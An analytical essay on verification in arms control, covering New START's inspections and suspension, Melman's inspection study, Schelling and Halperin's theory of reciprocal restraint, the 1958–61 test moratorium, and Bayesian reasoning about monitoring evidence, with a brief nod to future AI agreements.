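# Verification as confidence-building in arms control and AI agreements

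## What verification is and why it cannot prove compliance

Verification, in arms control, is the process by which one party to an agreement judges whether the others are keeping it. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reviewed the agreements signed since the Second World War and found that states had slowly and steadily accepted a wider range of methods, from satellites that each side operates for itself to foreign inspectors on the ground. A government can sometimes use these methods to prove that a rival has broken an agreement, but it cannot prove that the rival has kept one, so it has to decide how much doubt it can accept. Researchers who now propose agreements between states on advanced artificial intelligence draw on the same methods and face the same difficulty.

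Monitoring is the part of verification that collects information about what a party to an agreement is doing, for example by photographing missile fields from orbit or counting the warheads on a missile. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but verification is the whole process of judging whether that party complies, based on monitoring and anything else a government knows. Officials then issue a finding, and political leaders decide what, if anything, to do about it. In his survey of treaties, Krass listed monitoring techniques separately from compliance procedures, which are the consultations and commissions in which the parties argue over ambiguous evidence.

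A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, makes a rival's conduct easier to predict. It usually does not limit any weapon, so there may be nothing to verify. The same act can also be used for verification. If no treaty limits missiles, a country that tells a rival it has moved one is only extending a courtesy, but under a treaty that limits them, the rival can use that notice as evidence when checking compliance.

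### What New START let each side see

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, combined most of these tools. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. From February 2018, it limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) sets out how warheads were counted. Each reentry vehicle (the casing that brings a warhead back through the atmosphere) on a missile counted as one warhead, and each heavy bomber counted as one warhead regardless of how many it could carry.

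The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) lists the parts of the verification regime: agreed definitions, rules protecting each side's own intelligence collection, a shared database, notifications and inspections. Most of the information came from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems, used without entering the other's territory. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the U.S. Congress, treats data exchanges and inspections as additions meant to confirm what the two sides had told each other. Satellites are good at finding large objects such as silos, submarines and bombers, but not at counting the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The State Department conceded that national technical means could not supply all the information on their own.

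Twice a year, each side declared to the other how many warheads it had deployed in total, how many were on land-based and on submarine-launched missiles, and how many were at each missile or submarine base open to inspection. These declarations were only claims, but they gave the other side's analysts a baseline and specific figures that later observations could contradict.

Notifications kept the baseline current between updates. If Russia moved a missile into storage, or removed the missiles from a submarine before a long overhaul, it had to report the change, and American analysts could subtract those warheads from the count. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year, including one each time a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country.

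Under New START, inspectors checked each side's declarations. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were Type One inspections, at sites with both deployed and non-deployed systems, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed systems. Such a quota is as much a political bargain as a technical one. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators had failed to agree on a number of inspections for a nuclear test ban. In a Type One inspection of a missile base, the hosts first declared how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the hosts could cover the reentry vehicles to protect their design, as long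 as the inspectors could still count them.

Ten such inspections a year meant a direct count on at most ten missiles, out of a force of several hundred. The treaty's defenders had a fair answer to complaints that this was too little. Its predecessor, START I, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, one New START visit could gather information that had sometimes taken two visits under START I. Inspectors also had fewer sites to visit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 in Russia, compared with 70 in four former Soviet republics under START I. But New START's 18 annual visits could reach only about half of those 35 sites. The new treaty also dropped START I's continuous monitoring at Votkinsk, the plant where Russia built its newer missiles, and this worried some observers.

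New START capped deployed strategic warheads, so its inspectors had no mandate to count Russia's reserve warheads in storage or its shorter-range weapons, of which Russia had far more than the United States.

### The end of the inspections

*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) recounts that the United States and Russia agreed in 2020 to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Inspections never resumed. Russia refused them in 2022, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access, and according to the Arms Control Association it also postponed a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handles such disputes. On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress for the first time that it could not certify Russian compliance, though it did not conclude that Russia had built up its forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the department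 thought Russia had probably been under the 1,550-warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant.

On 28 February, Russia declared the treaty suspended and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States stopped sending its own data in March and its notifications in June. That summer the State Department still saw no significant Russian activity above the treaty's limits, but it warned that American confidence "will diminish over time" if Russia kept ignoring the verification provisions, as quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*.

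The department's report on 2024 distinguishes between breaking the treaty's procedures, exceeding its warhead limit, and threatening American national security. Russia had broken the procedures, which was easy to establish because refusing an inspection is itself evidence of a breach. It was harder to establish whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limit. The department had high confidence that Russia had not gone above the treaty's limits on any large scale. It also thought that Russia had probably been close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded that number slightly for part of the time, and it declined to say whether Russia had complied with the limit. The department did not determine that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

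Without inspections, satellites and other intelligence could still rule out a large build-up, but a small excess was much harder to confirm or dismiss. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the suspicion of a slight excess rested on national technical means, with no inspector in the country. Washington had lost the declared baseline and the occasional hand count that might have settled a dispute over a few dozen warheads. The State Department itself wrote that resumed inspections and data exchanges "would not have eliminated all uncertainty" about the precise number, though it called the information they would have provided uniquely valuable.

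New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, without verification, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their joint statement. A day later, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal arms-control talks would begin, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Some older confidence-building measures have outlived the treaty, including an agreement between Washington and Moscow to warn each other before certain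 missile launches, which the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests extending to China.

### Why clean inspections do not add up to proof

New START's verification was about as thorough as any that two rival nuclear powers have managed this century, but even while it was working, it left some doubt about compliance. More inspectors would have reduced that doubt without eliminating it, because the limit has more to do with logic than with equipment.

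Suppose a treaty requires each side to declare every missile it owns. An inspector can prove that a country has broken the treaty by finding one undeclared missile, but proving compliance would require knowing that there was no such missile anywhere in the country on any day the treaty was in force. Even if a thousand inspections find nothing, there could still be a missile somewhere the inspectors have not looked.

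As an invented example, suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles, 20 of them carry one more warhead than declared, and inspectors pick ten missiles at random each year. The chance that all ten match the declaration is roughly 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so inspectors will more likely than not miss the cheating in any given year. If the cheating continues for five years, the chance that they miss it every time falls below one in ten. Clean inspections are therefore evidence of compliance, and the evidence gets stronger as they accumulate, but the chance of missing the cheating never reaches zero. The calculation also covers only the declared missiles, not any kept where inspectors do not go.

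Evidence of a violation is not always clear-cut. An inspector who counts four reentry vehicles on a missile declared to carry three has found a false declaration, but the hosts may call it a clerical error, and the country's total may still be within the 1,550-warhead limit. In New START's last years, the State Department had evidence strong enough to record "a serious compliance concern" but too weak for a finding either way on the warhead limit. Governments can in principle prove a violation but not compliance, and in practice they often have proof of neither.

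### Melman's study of 1958

In 1957 Seymour Melman began leading a group of specialists who studied whether any inspection system could police a disarmament agreement that banned the production of all major weapons. They used the United States as the model country, worked only from public information, and set up three "evasion teams" to invent ways of beating the inspectors. Melman (1958) reported in *Inspection for Disarmament* that workable systems were possible. He concluded that inspection could make evasion extremely difficult, that no design could guarantee perfect compliance, and that flawless reliability was "not necessary for workability."

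Melman's case for optimism began with the amount of work a secret missile program would require. He estimated that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate one of the world's larger land areas. At about 400,000 hours of labor per missile, that meant 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of work, which he thought a secret program would have to finish in about two years. Each missile had tens of thousands of parts, made in many kinds of factory. The evader would have to hide the work at many of these places at once, while inspectors would need to detect it at only a few. This advantage is the best reply to the argument that inspection is useless because it cannot prove compliance.

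The reply works for production, but much less well for weapons that already exist. A government could hide part of its stockpile before the inspectors arrived, and they would then have no factory to watch. Melman treated hidden inventories as a separate problem. One of his contributors, Walter Levison, compared finding buried missiles from the air to looking for manhole covers from 50,000 feet. Inspectors could not rely on budget records either, because the missiles would cost perhaps $400 million to $800 million, a sum that Melman thought a government could feasibly conceal. He proposed using several methods together, since they do not all miss the same things, and giving the inspectors the power to follow up anything suspicious.

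He concluded by comparing risks, and judged that the security gained by relaxing the arms race was well worth the chance that somebody might successfully evade the agreement. One can dispute how he weighed these risks, and he seems overconfident given his own findings on buried missiles and hidden stockpiles. But it is the right kind of argument, because it compares the risk of being cheated with the risk of having no agreement. Critics of a treaty sometimes treat the second risk as zero. Frank Blackaby, the institute's director, similarly observed in his preface to Krass's book that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all.

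A government without proof of compliance must still decide whether staying in the agreement is reasonable. It can weigh evidence that is always incomplete, its view of what the other side would gain by cheating and lose if caught, and its rough knowledge of what it could do itself if the agreement failed. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin put the question of whether these together are enough near the center of their 1961 account of arms control.

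## Schelling and Halperin's account of arms control

In his 1960 Daedalus essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted as Schelling, 2005), the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on weapons while thoroughly distrusting each other. He developed the argument the following year in *Strategy and Arms Control*, a book he wrote with Morton Halperin.

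The essay was one of about twenty papers in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of Daedalus. Most of the contributors had reviewed one another's drafts at a closed conference that May. Jerome Wiesner, who chaired the issue's guest editorial board, wrote in his foreword that there was little to read on the subject because hardly anyone had worked on it, not because of secrecy. According to Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, many members of the incoming Kennedy administration had Schelling and Halperin's book within weeks of the inauguration. Two decades later, Schelling (1980) was still referring readers to it for his thoughts on arms control.

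Both works start from the weapons of the time. Missiles and hydrogen bombs had increased the advantage of striking first and cut the time for deciding whether to strike. A government that feared war was coming therefore had a reason to start it. Its rival knew this and had the same reason, so each might attack mainly because it expected the other to. Schelling wrote in the essay, "We and the Russians are trapped by our military technology." The book, as Gavin quotes it, describes the two sides as only "to some extent trapped."

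### A shared interest that needs no trust

Schelling denied that every Soviet gain was an American loss, because both countries could lose, and each would lose most in a nuclear war. Unless Moscow had already decided to attack, both governments wanted to reduce the advantage of striking first, even if each had to give up some of its own ability to do so. They also wanted to avoid false alarms and to keep third countries from dragging them into a war, and they might save money by not buying weapons that canceled each other out.

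Schelling thought that arms control did not depend on good faith, and that pretending to trust each other might even keep the two sides from seeing their common interest clearly. He pointed to ancient despots who hated one another but kept the peace by exchanging hostages, drinking wine from the same glass, and even exchanging spies so that each could get authentic information about the other. These arrangements either gave a ruler something to lose by treachery or made treachery easy to notice.

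Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, reports a different view from Kerry Kartchner, who holds that arms control stakes a nation's survival on little more than trust and the expectation that the other side will hold back too. Schelling would have relied on that expectation without the trust. The difference matters for verification because a government has much more evidence for judging a rival's self-interest than its sincerity. It can check a prediction based on self-interest against observable evidence such as the rival's forces, budget and state of technology, though the prediction may still be wrong.

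Schelling and Halperin saw arms control as part of military strategy. Near the end of their book, in a line Larsen quotes, they wrote that the aims of the two "should be substantially the same." They gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to lower the cost of preparing for it.

Disarmament is at most one means to these aims, and some measures that serve them involve no disarmament. Schelling thought the United States might be safer if both sides bought more missile submarines. Such submarines are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so their owner has less need to fire quickly. He also warned that arms control could cost more money than it saved, since secure forces and reliable communications are expensive. The aims can therefore conflict. In practice, Larsen writes, preventing war came to overshadow the other two. He adds that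 many supporters of disarmament regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

In considering how to limit a war's destruction, Schelling came to what may be the hardest verification problem in the essay. Suppose a nuclear war has begun, and Moscow sends an urgent message offering to surrender. The Americans cannot even be sure that the Soviets are keeping a promise not to test weapons, and now a pause of one hour might give one side a military advantage. Wrongly believing the message or wrongly ignoring it would do tremendous harm. Schelling asked how the Soviets could prove that they meant it, and whether American forces had any way to check. He had no answer, but he thought that planners should look for one before a war began.

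### Each side abstains while the other does

When neither trust nor a world government holds an arms-control agreement together, Schelling saw the main sanction as the expectation that "each will abstain only if the other does." A country that resumes testing or building loses the benefit of its rival's restraint, because the rival can resume too. The rival doesn't need a court's permission or a specially devised punishment to respond.

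The threat works only if each government prefers a mutual halt to testing by both sides. If Moscow would rather compete openly, an American promise to resume testing will not frighten it. Each side must also have a fair chance of detecting the other's tests, because a country that tests without being detected benefits from its own tests while its rival holds back. Reciprocity therefore deters only violations that the other side is likely to detect, and later writers built formal models of how likely detection has to be.

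An agreement that rests on this sanction need not be a treaty. Schelling thought the two superpowers already practiced a good deal of arms control that they had never negotiated. Their bombers on patrol stayed on their own side of certain lines. Neither side jammed the other's military communications or secretly attacked its submarines in peacetime, at least not very much, and both abstained from assassination. Each held back partly because it expected the other to do the same. A government conveyed a rule by keeping to it, perhaps conspicuously, and waiting to see whether its rival would too.

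Schelling's best evidence came from limited wars, in which enemies observed limits that no document required. He expected Washington and Moscow to go to some length to keep their own troops from fighting each other directly. He also expected them to refrain from using nuclear weapons in some limited wars, even though both governments often officially denied that such restraint was possible. He doubted that a written agreement would make this restraint much stronger, and thought a limit might be more persuasive if it visibly rested on the enemy's self-interest than if it was presented as resting on a signed agreement.

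Schelling may have undervalued signed treaties, which can create things that tacit restraint cannot, such as New START's shared database and inspection rights. But the end of New START's verification also followed his logic of reciprocity, since the United States withheld its data and notifications only after Russia had done so.

### Why the limits have to be simple

Governments that bargain through conduct can't convey much detail. An enemy can probably work out the rule if an air force stops bombing at a river, but may not realize there is a rule if the air force spares only certain bridges on certain days. Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to follow obvious lines, such as a border, a coast, a parallel of latitude, or the difference between sending an ally supplies and sending it soldiers. Governments can converge far more easily on a ban on any use of nuclear weapons than on a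 ban on using those above a certain size.

He applied the same reasoning to nuclear tests. If each country chose for itself which explosive yields, altitudes and places to give up, they would probably choose differently, and after every ambiguous event they would have to ask whether someone had broken the understanding. A halt to all tests leaves much less to argue about. It also has a political advantage, because although any limit will hurt one side more than the other, a simple one looks less like one side dictated it when its terms come from the structure of the problem.

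This advice is hard to reconcile with another part of the essay. Schelling insisted that nobody could tell whether a weapon was good or bad for stability without careful strategic analysis. A reconnaissance satellite might warn a defender of an attack or help an attacker find targets. Missiles in underground silos might seem safe one year and vulnerable a few years later, once the other side's missiles had become more accurate. Such analysis leads to fine distinctions and therefore to complicated rules, which two suspicious governments can't agree on tacitly and may not manage to negotiate at all.

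Schelling saw the difficulty and did not claim to have solved it. He noted that a rule could be out of date by the time the parties had agreed on it. Separating measures also made each one more lopsided, whereas the biases might partly cancel in a larger package. In the test-ban talks, Americans disagreed more about whether a ban on small tests was in their interest than about whether a ban on all tests was.

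States can still agree on limits that are matters of degree, but they then need many more rules and checks. New START's warhead ceiling, for example, required definitions, counting rules, declarations and inspections. A ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI model would be a limit of the same kind.

### What inspection is for

For most of the first nuclear decade, the United States insisted on proof that intrusive inspections worked before any weapons controls could begin. The Soviet Union took an incompatible position, and the talks made no progress. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher traces the alternative approach to the early 1950s, when a State Department advisory committee under Robert Oppenheimer proposed limiting both arsenals so that neither side had to fear a sudden, decisive attack. The committee wanted verification that could detect major violations without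 demanding more openness than the Soviet Union would accept.

Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues around Harvard and MIT took a similar view a decade later. Gallagher writes that members of this "Cambridge community" would settle for national technical means if these could deter or detect militarily significant violations in time to prevent harm to national security. On this view, monitoring is meant to protect the country from the consequences of cheating. A monitoring system can do that even if it misses many small violations, as long as it gives warning of a large build-up in time.

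Inspection is only one influence on whether a country cheats. Gallagher explains that analysts of stability judge a measure partly by how it changes the incentives to attack, escalate or break the agreement. An agreement that leaves both sides with large, secure forces gives a cheater little to gain, so it can work with weaker inspection than one that leaves each side vulnerable.

Schelling and Halperin also rejected the comparison between a treaty violation and a crime. In Gallagher's account of the book, they treated handling compliance as a continuation of the negotiations. The parties would keep discussing what the rules meant and whether both were following them. If one was not, they would discuss why, how to correct the problem, and what would happen if it continued.

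This lowers the standard of evidence. A government that sees an unexplained convoy at a missile base needs only enough evidence to justify asking about it, not proof that would satisfy a court. The answer, or a refusal to answer, is further evidence. If doubts persist, the government can take precautions or reduce its own restraint without proving a violation. The approach suits the ambiguous evidence that monitoring usually produces. Its weakness is that a violator can continue the violation while it talks, or stop talking altogether.

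The essay adds that the inspected country may want the inspectors to succeed. In 1960 many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Schelling observed that a government without good information might assume a larger gap than existed and start a crash program to close it. The Soviet Union would then have to spend money to keep up, and the risk of war might rise. So if the gap was smaller than the Americans feared, it might prefer that they knew its true size.

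To illustrate, Schelling supposed that each side felt reasonably safe as long as its rival had fewer than twice as many missiles. If each knew what the other had and was building, both could stop at a modest number. If neither knew, each might feel compelled to build without limit, for fear of falling too far behind. He admitted that no such simple calculation was possible with real weapons, but he thought the principle sound.

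A government in this position has to offer evidence that the other side can believe, because a dishonest government would make the same announcements as an honest one. It has to do this without revealing where its missiles are, which would help an attacker. It also gives up the chance to bluff or to gain a lead in secret. Schelling thought arms control required accepting these losses. The United States had less to lose than the Soviet Union, because the Soviets probably already knew most of what they needed to know about American forces.

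For the same reason, he suggested that the United States might benefit from having Soviet observers on its territory. If a radar fault or an accident convinced Moscow that an attack was under way, Washington would badly want to show that its bombers were still on the ground. Soviet officials living near the bases could check and report home through channels that Moscow trusted. They would need to be there already, because there might be no time after the alarm to choose them, brief them and fly them over.

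### Cheating when few weapons remain

Schelling disagreed most sharply with advocates of disarmament about the effects of having few weapons. He argued that cheating has greater consequences when arsenals are small, because a given number of hidden weapons makes more difference when the other side has few of its own. An arms race that started from a low level might also be more violent than one that started from a high level.

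His two-to-one rule can show how quickly the problem grows as arsenals shrink. If each country has 1,000 missiles, a cheater would have to hide another 1,000 to reach the danger point. If each has only 20, it would have to hide 20. By Melman's estimate of the labor in each missile, the first program would take about 200,000 man-years and the second about 4,000. Inspectors would be looking for a program one-fiftieth the size, and missing it would do just as much harm. If neither country were supposed to have any missiles, a single hidden one would give its owner a monopoly.

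Schelling used the American reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as an example of the safety that comes with large forces. He thought Americans had stayed fairly complacent because they felt too well armed for any single Soviet achievement to upset the balance. By this reasoning, a slight Russian excess over New START's warhead limit would have mattered little, but the same excess would have been far more alarming under a treaty that allowed only fifty warheads.

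The argument depends, however, on what the hidden weapons could do. If a country keeps its 20 missiles on submarines that nobody can find, a rival with 40 still can't attack without expecting terrible retaliation, so the two-to-one ratio matters little. Gavin notes that some strategists thought a few survivable weapons were enough for deterrence. Cheating at low numbers is most dangerous when the hidden weapons could destroy the declared ones, or when the victim has no weapons at all. So reductions need not make an agreement impossible to verify, but the parties would have to make sure the remaining weapons could survive an attack, as well as limit their number.

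### The nuclear-test moratorium

Schelling had a current example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, while their diplomats in Geneva discussed a permanent ban. No treaty required this, and none of them had a right to inspect the others. Schelling could not be sure that the Soviet Union was keeping to the moratorium, but he thought it probably was, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise.

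He did not believe that public opinion could fully explain this restraint. Each side gave up improvements to its weapons but could see the other doing the same, and each would probably resume if the other did. He therefore called the moratorium a genuine case of arms control. He answered the objection that it was tentative and conditional by saying that a signed agreement might be just as tentative.

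Meanwhile, between two conferences in the formal talks, scientists had worked out that a country might muffle an underground explosion through a technique called decoupling, which made a ban look harder to police than it had a year earlier. Schelling thought negotiators should always expect such surprises. Even if they solved decoupling, somebody might find another way to cheat the following year, so a government that refused to sign until it had closed every loophole might never sign anything.

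On 1 September 1961, about a year after the essay appeared, the Soviet Union began testing again. The United States followed two weeks later.

The moratorium lasted almost three years without inspectors, a respectable result for an arrangement between enemies. It ended as one would expect from Schelling's account, with one side resuming tests and the other following. The threat of such a response is supposed to prevent a breach, but it failed to do so here. By the summer of 1961 the Soviet leaders must have expected the Americans to respond, and they went ahead anyway, presumably because they had come to prefer that both sides test. Schelling had recognized that restraint lasts only as long as both sides find it in their interest, but neither he nor anyone else could reliably tell when that was about to change.

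The Americans lacked warning that the Soviet Union was about to resume testing. Better detection of secret explosions would not have helped, because the Soviet Union tested openly. A country can observe a moratorium while preparing its next series of tests, and when it resumes, it will have results before its rival does. Inspectors at the test sites might have noticed such preparations, which the moratorium did not forbid. We also cannot infer from the open resumption whether anyone had secretly carried out small tests before then.

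A treaty would not necessarily have held. Russia suspended New START, a signed and ratified treaty, by declaration. New START had by then been in force for twelve years, about four times as long as the moratorium lasted, but the two cases differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether a treaty would have lasted longer. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permitted underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. It restricted tests by location rather than size, much as Schelling had recommended.

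### The case against stability

Schelling's proposals served a broader goal that he called stability. He considered deterrence stable when neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, so neither had a reason to rush into war during a crisis. This requires both countries to remain vulnerable. Gavin argues that this goal conflicted with Schelling's own advice on other subjects and with what the United States was trying to do.

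His main evidence is a memo Schelling wrote in July 1961, less than two months before the Soviet tests, when Moscow was threatening the Western position in Berlin. NATO could not defend the city with conventional forces. Schelling advised President Kennedy that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use only a few, to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a wider war, and that the military value of the targets hardly mattered. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official at the time, later described the flaw in this advice. If the Americans fired three weapons, the Soviets might fire six, and the Americans twelve, until one side decided it was better to strike first with everything.

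Schelling proposed a plan to keep both sides from fearing a sudden attack, but he also recommended that one of them deliberately increase that fear. It is hard to see how this would have reassured anyone. Gavin quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who was sympathetic to Schelling but noticed that he stressed the need to reassure an adversary when writing about arms control and the danger of appearing weak when writing about deterrence. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found the same tension in all the key strategists of the time.

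One defense of Schelling is that both dangers were real. A government may need to convince its rival both that it will not attack without provocation and that it will fight if attacked, and these messages are compatible. But the Berlin memo went further by treating the risk of losing control as a tool, and on this point Gavin's argument is stronger.

Gavin's second charge concerns American policy. Washington promised to defend West Germany with American nuclear weapons to keep it from seeking its own. The promise was easier to believe if the United States had some nuclear advantage and might use its weapons first. A country that accepts equal vulnerability gives up both. The historian James Cameron, whom Gavin cites, concludes that reinforcing this promise ran counter to Schelling's prescription. After the arms-control treaties of 1972, the United States spent heavily on accurate missiles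 such as the MX and the Trident D-5, which could threaten Soviet forces. President Nixon, who signed those treaties, wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the reasoning behind stability.

Gavin also doubts the history behind the idea. Schelling and his colleagues feared surprise attacks like Pearl Harbor and accidental wars like the one they believed had begun in 1914. But Japan attacked after a long and open diplomatic conflict, and most historians now think political decisions mattered more than mobilization schedules in 1914. And if nuclear weapons deter war almost automatically, as some strategists believed, it is unclear why governments needed to negotiate so hard over missile defenses that few American experts expected to work.

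In a 2013 foreword that Gavin quotes, Schelling replied that everybody had understood what stability meant and that the policies it inspired were "sensible, simple, and effective." This is a weak answer to the charge of inconsistency, since it mostly restates his position. Gallagher, though also a critic, gives the idea more substantial credit. She writes that it provided the intellectual basis for agreements that helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, restrain the arms race and manage crises.

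The criticisms also weaken the account of reciprocal restraint less than the larger theory of stability. The United States could seek an advantage over the Soviet Union and still prefer particular limits to none. Gavin himself says that both sides accepted the numerical limits of 1972 while competing in the quality of their weapons. His preferred example of a political solution is the superpowers' 1963 understanding over Europe, in which the United States undertook to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on West Berlin. That understanding was a set of implicit bargains between adversaries, very close to what Schelling had described in 1960. It did not require equal vulnerability, since the United States was then far ahead in nuclear weapons.

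Gallagher objects that Schelling and Halperin's approach leaves out politics by treating foreign leaders' intentions as fixed and then having experts calculate the effects of a given limit. In her account, the officials who came to power with Ronald Reagan in 1981 assumed instead that the danger came from aggressive Soviet leaders, and they wanted superior American forces, whereas Schelling had wanted secure forces on both sides. Gallagher points out that neither camp could refute the other with evidence, because each interpreted the evidence according to its existing beliefs. An official who thought the Soviet Union was seeking superiority could see preparations to cheat in a satellite photograph of a new missile site, while a colleague who thought the Soviet Union mainly feared attack could see a routine replacement.

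## How monitoring evidence changes beliefs about compliance

Two officials can both reason well and still draw opposite conclusions from the same photograph of a Soviet missile site, because their conclusions should also depend on how likely each thought cheating was beforehand. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how to combine that earlier belief with the new evidence.

### Bayes' rule

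A government's prior belief, p, is the probability it assigned to cheating before it saw the new evidence. The detection probability, d, is the chance that monitoring raises an alarm when there is a violation. The false-alarm probability, f, is the chance that it raises one when there is no violation.

An alarm can arise in two ways. Either the other side is cheating and monitoring has picked it up, which had a chance of p × d, or the other side is complying and the alarm is false, which had a chance of (1 − p) × f. The new belief in cheating is the share of all alarms that are true ones:

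P(cheating | alarm) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The vertical bar means "given." For a clean report, the calculation compares the violations that monitoring misses with all the cases in which it raises no alarm:

P(cheating | clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other side is cheating. Its monitoring detects cheating 80 percent of the time, and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when the other side is complying. In 1,000 such situations, the other side would cheat in 100 and comply in 900. Monitoring would raise 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so an alarm should raise the government's belief in cheating to 80 out of 170, or about 47 percent. Of the 830 clean reports, 20 would be cases of undetected cheating, so a clean report should lower the belief to about 2.4 percent.

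Even after an alarm from a system this good, cheating is slightly less likely than not. Compliance was so much more common to begin with that, even at a modest false alarm rate, false alarms outnumber real ones.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. This system is eight times as likely to raise an alarm about a cheater as about a country that complies, so an alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, treats this multiplier, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, as the strength of the evidence. A clean report is 4.5 times as likely from a country that complies as from a cheater, so it divides the odds of cheating by 4.5.

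The prior is always a judgment, because there is no large set of identical treaties from which to count the cheaters. The other two numbers are often judgments as well, so the 47 percent is no more reliable than the guesses behind it. The rule is still useful because it helps two people who disagree find which of the three numbers they disagree about.

### Why reasonable observers disagree

Suppose a second official, using the same monitoring system, starts with a 50 percent estimate of the chance of cheating. An alarm should raise that estimate to about 89 percent, and a clean report should lower it to about 18 percent. Even after a clean report, the second official doubts compliance more than the first did before seeing any evidence.

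The officials' estimates were 40 percentage points apart before the alarm and are about 42 points apart after it. A second, independent alarm would raise them to roughly 88 and 98 percent, so the estimates would converge if the evidence kept pointing the same way. But governments often have to judge a single odd event, and one alarm can leave two sensible people about as far apart as they were before.

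The game theorist O'Neill points out that a prior may rest on real experience of the other side's goals and political culture, so relying on one is not prejudice or stubbornness. A prior can also rest on the kind of reasoning Schelling recommended, about what a rival would gain by cheating and lose if the agreement collapsed.

Not every disagreement is justified under Bayes' rule, though. Each official should estimate how likely the photograph would be if the Soviets were cheating and if they were not, without letting his prior affect either estimate. An official who finds the photograph suspicious because he distrusts Moscow, and then includes that distrust in his prior, has counted it twice.

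In the *Conclusion* to his study for SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, Krass notes that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance with the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Reagan administration emphatically rejected this verdict on the same evidence. Krass warns that states, like individuals, tend to use evidence to reinforce existing attitudes. That tendency may explain the reversal, but a higher prior probability of Soviet violations could also have produced it without any error in reasoning, as could a stricter view of what counts as a violation.

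Officials who agree on the probability of cheating may still disagree about whether to accuse. O'Neill's rule compares the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. If a false accusation would do as much harm as a missed violation, a government should accuse once it thinks cheating is more than 50 percent likely. If a missed violation would be three times as harmful, it should accuse above 25 percent. At 47 percent, only a government that considers a missed violation three times as harmful would accuse.

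### Repeated reports and shared sources

Clean reports can build considerable confidence. From the 10 percent prior, one clean report lowers the estimated probability of cheating to 2.4 percent, a second to about 0.5 percent and a third to about 0.1 percent. Even the official who began at 50 percent would be down to about 1 percent after three.

These figures assume that the reports are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely, whether or not the other side is cheating. If three agencies study the same satellite photograph and each reports nothing unusual, the government has three opinions about one piece of evidence. The extra opinions may catch a careless reading, but they can't reveal a missile that was under a roof when the satellite passed.

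Partial dependence is more common and can be almost as bad. Suppose three satellites pass over on different days, but a violator that has hidden its missiles from the first has an 80 percent chance of hiding them from each of the others, because the same roof still covers them. If a compliant country has a 90 percent chance of a clean report each time, three clean reports lower the belief in cheating from 10 percent to about 1.9 percent, and the last two reports account for only half a percentage point of that drop.

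Adding a different kind of source is better than adding another of the same kind. A roof can hide a missile from a satellite's camera, but it can't prevent an engineer who knows about the missile from defecting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) lists the sources the United States had for watching Soviet forces, including photographic satellites, infrared sensors that detected the heat of a missile launch, listening posts (in Turkey, Norway and western China), underwater microphones, and human sources such as agents and defectors.

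Different instruments are not always independent. The Federation describes how analysts might learn from satellite pictures that a Soviet missile test was coming, then use a second satellite to collect the missile's radio signals and a radar ship in the North Pacific to track its warheads. This provides more information about each test that the pictures reveal. But if the pictures miss the preparations, the radar ship may not be sent to the right place, so a failure of one instrument can cause others to miss the test too.

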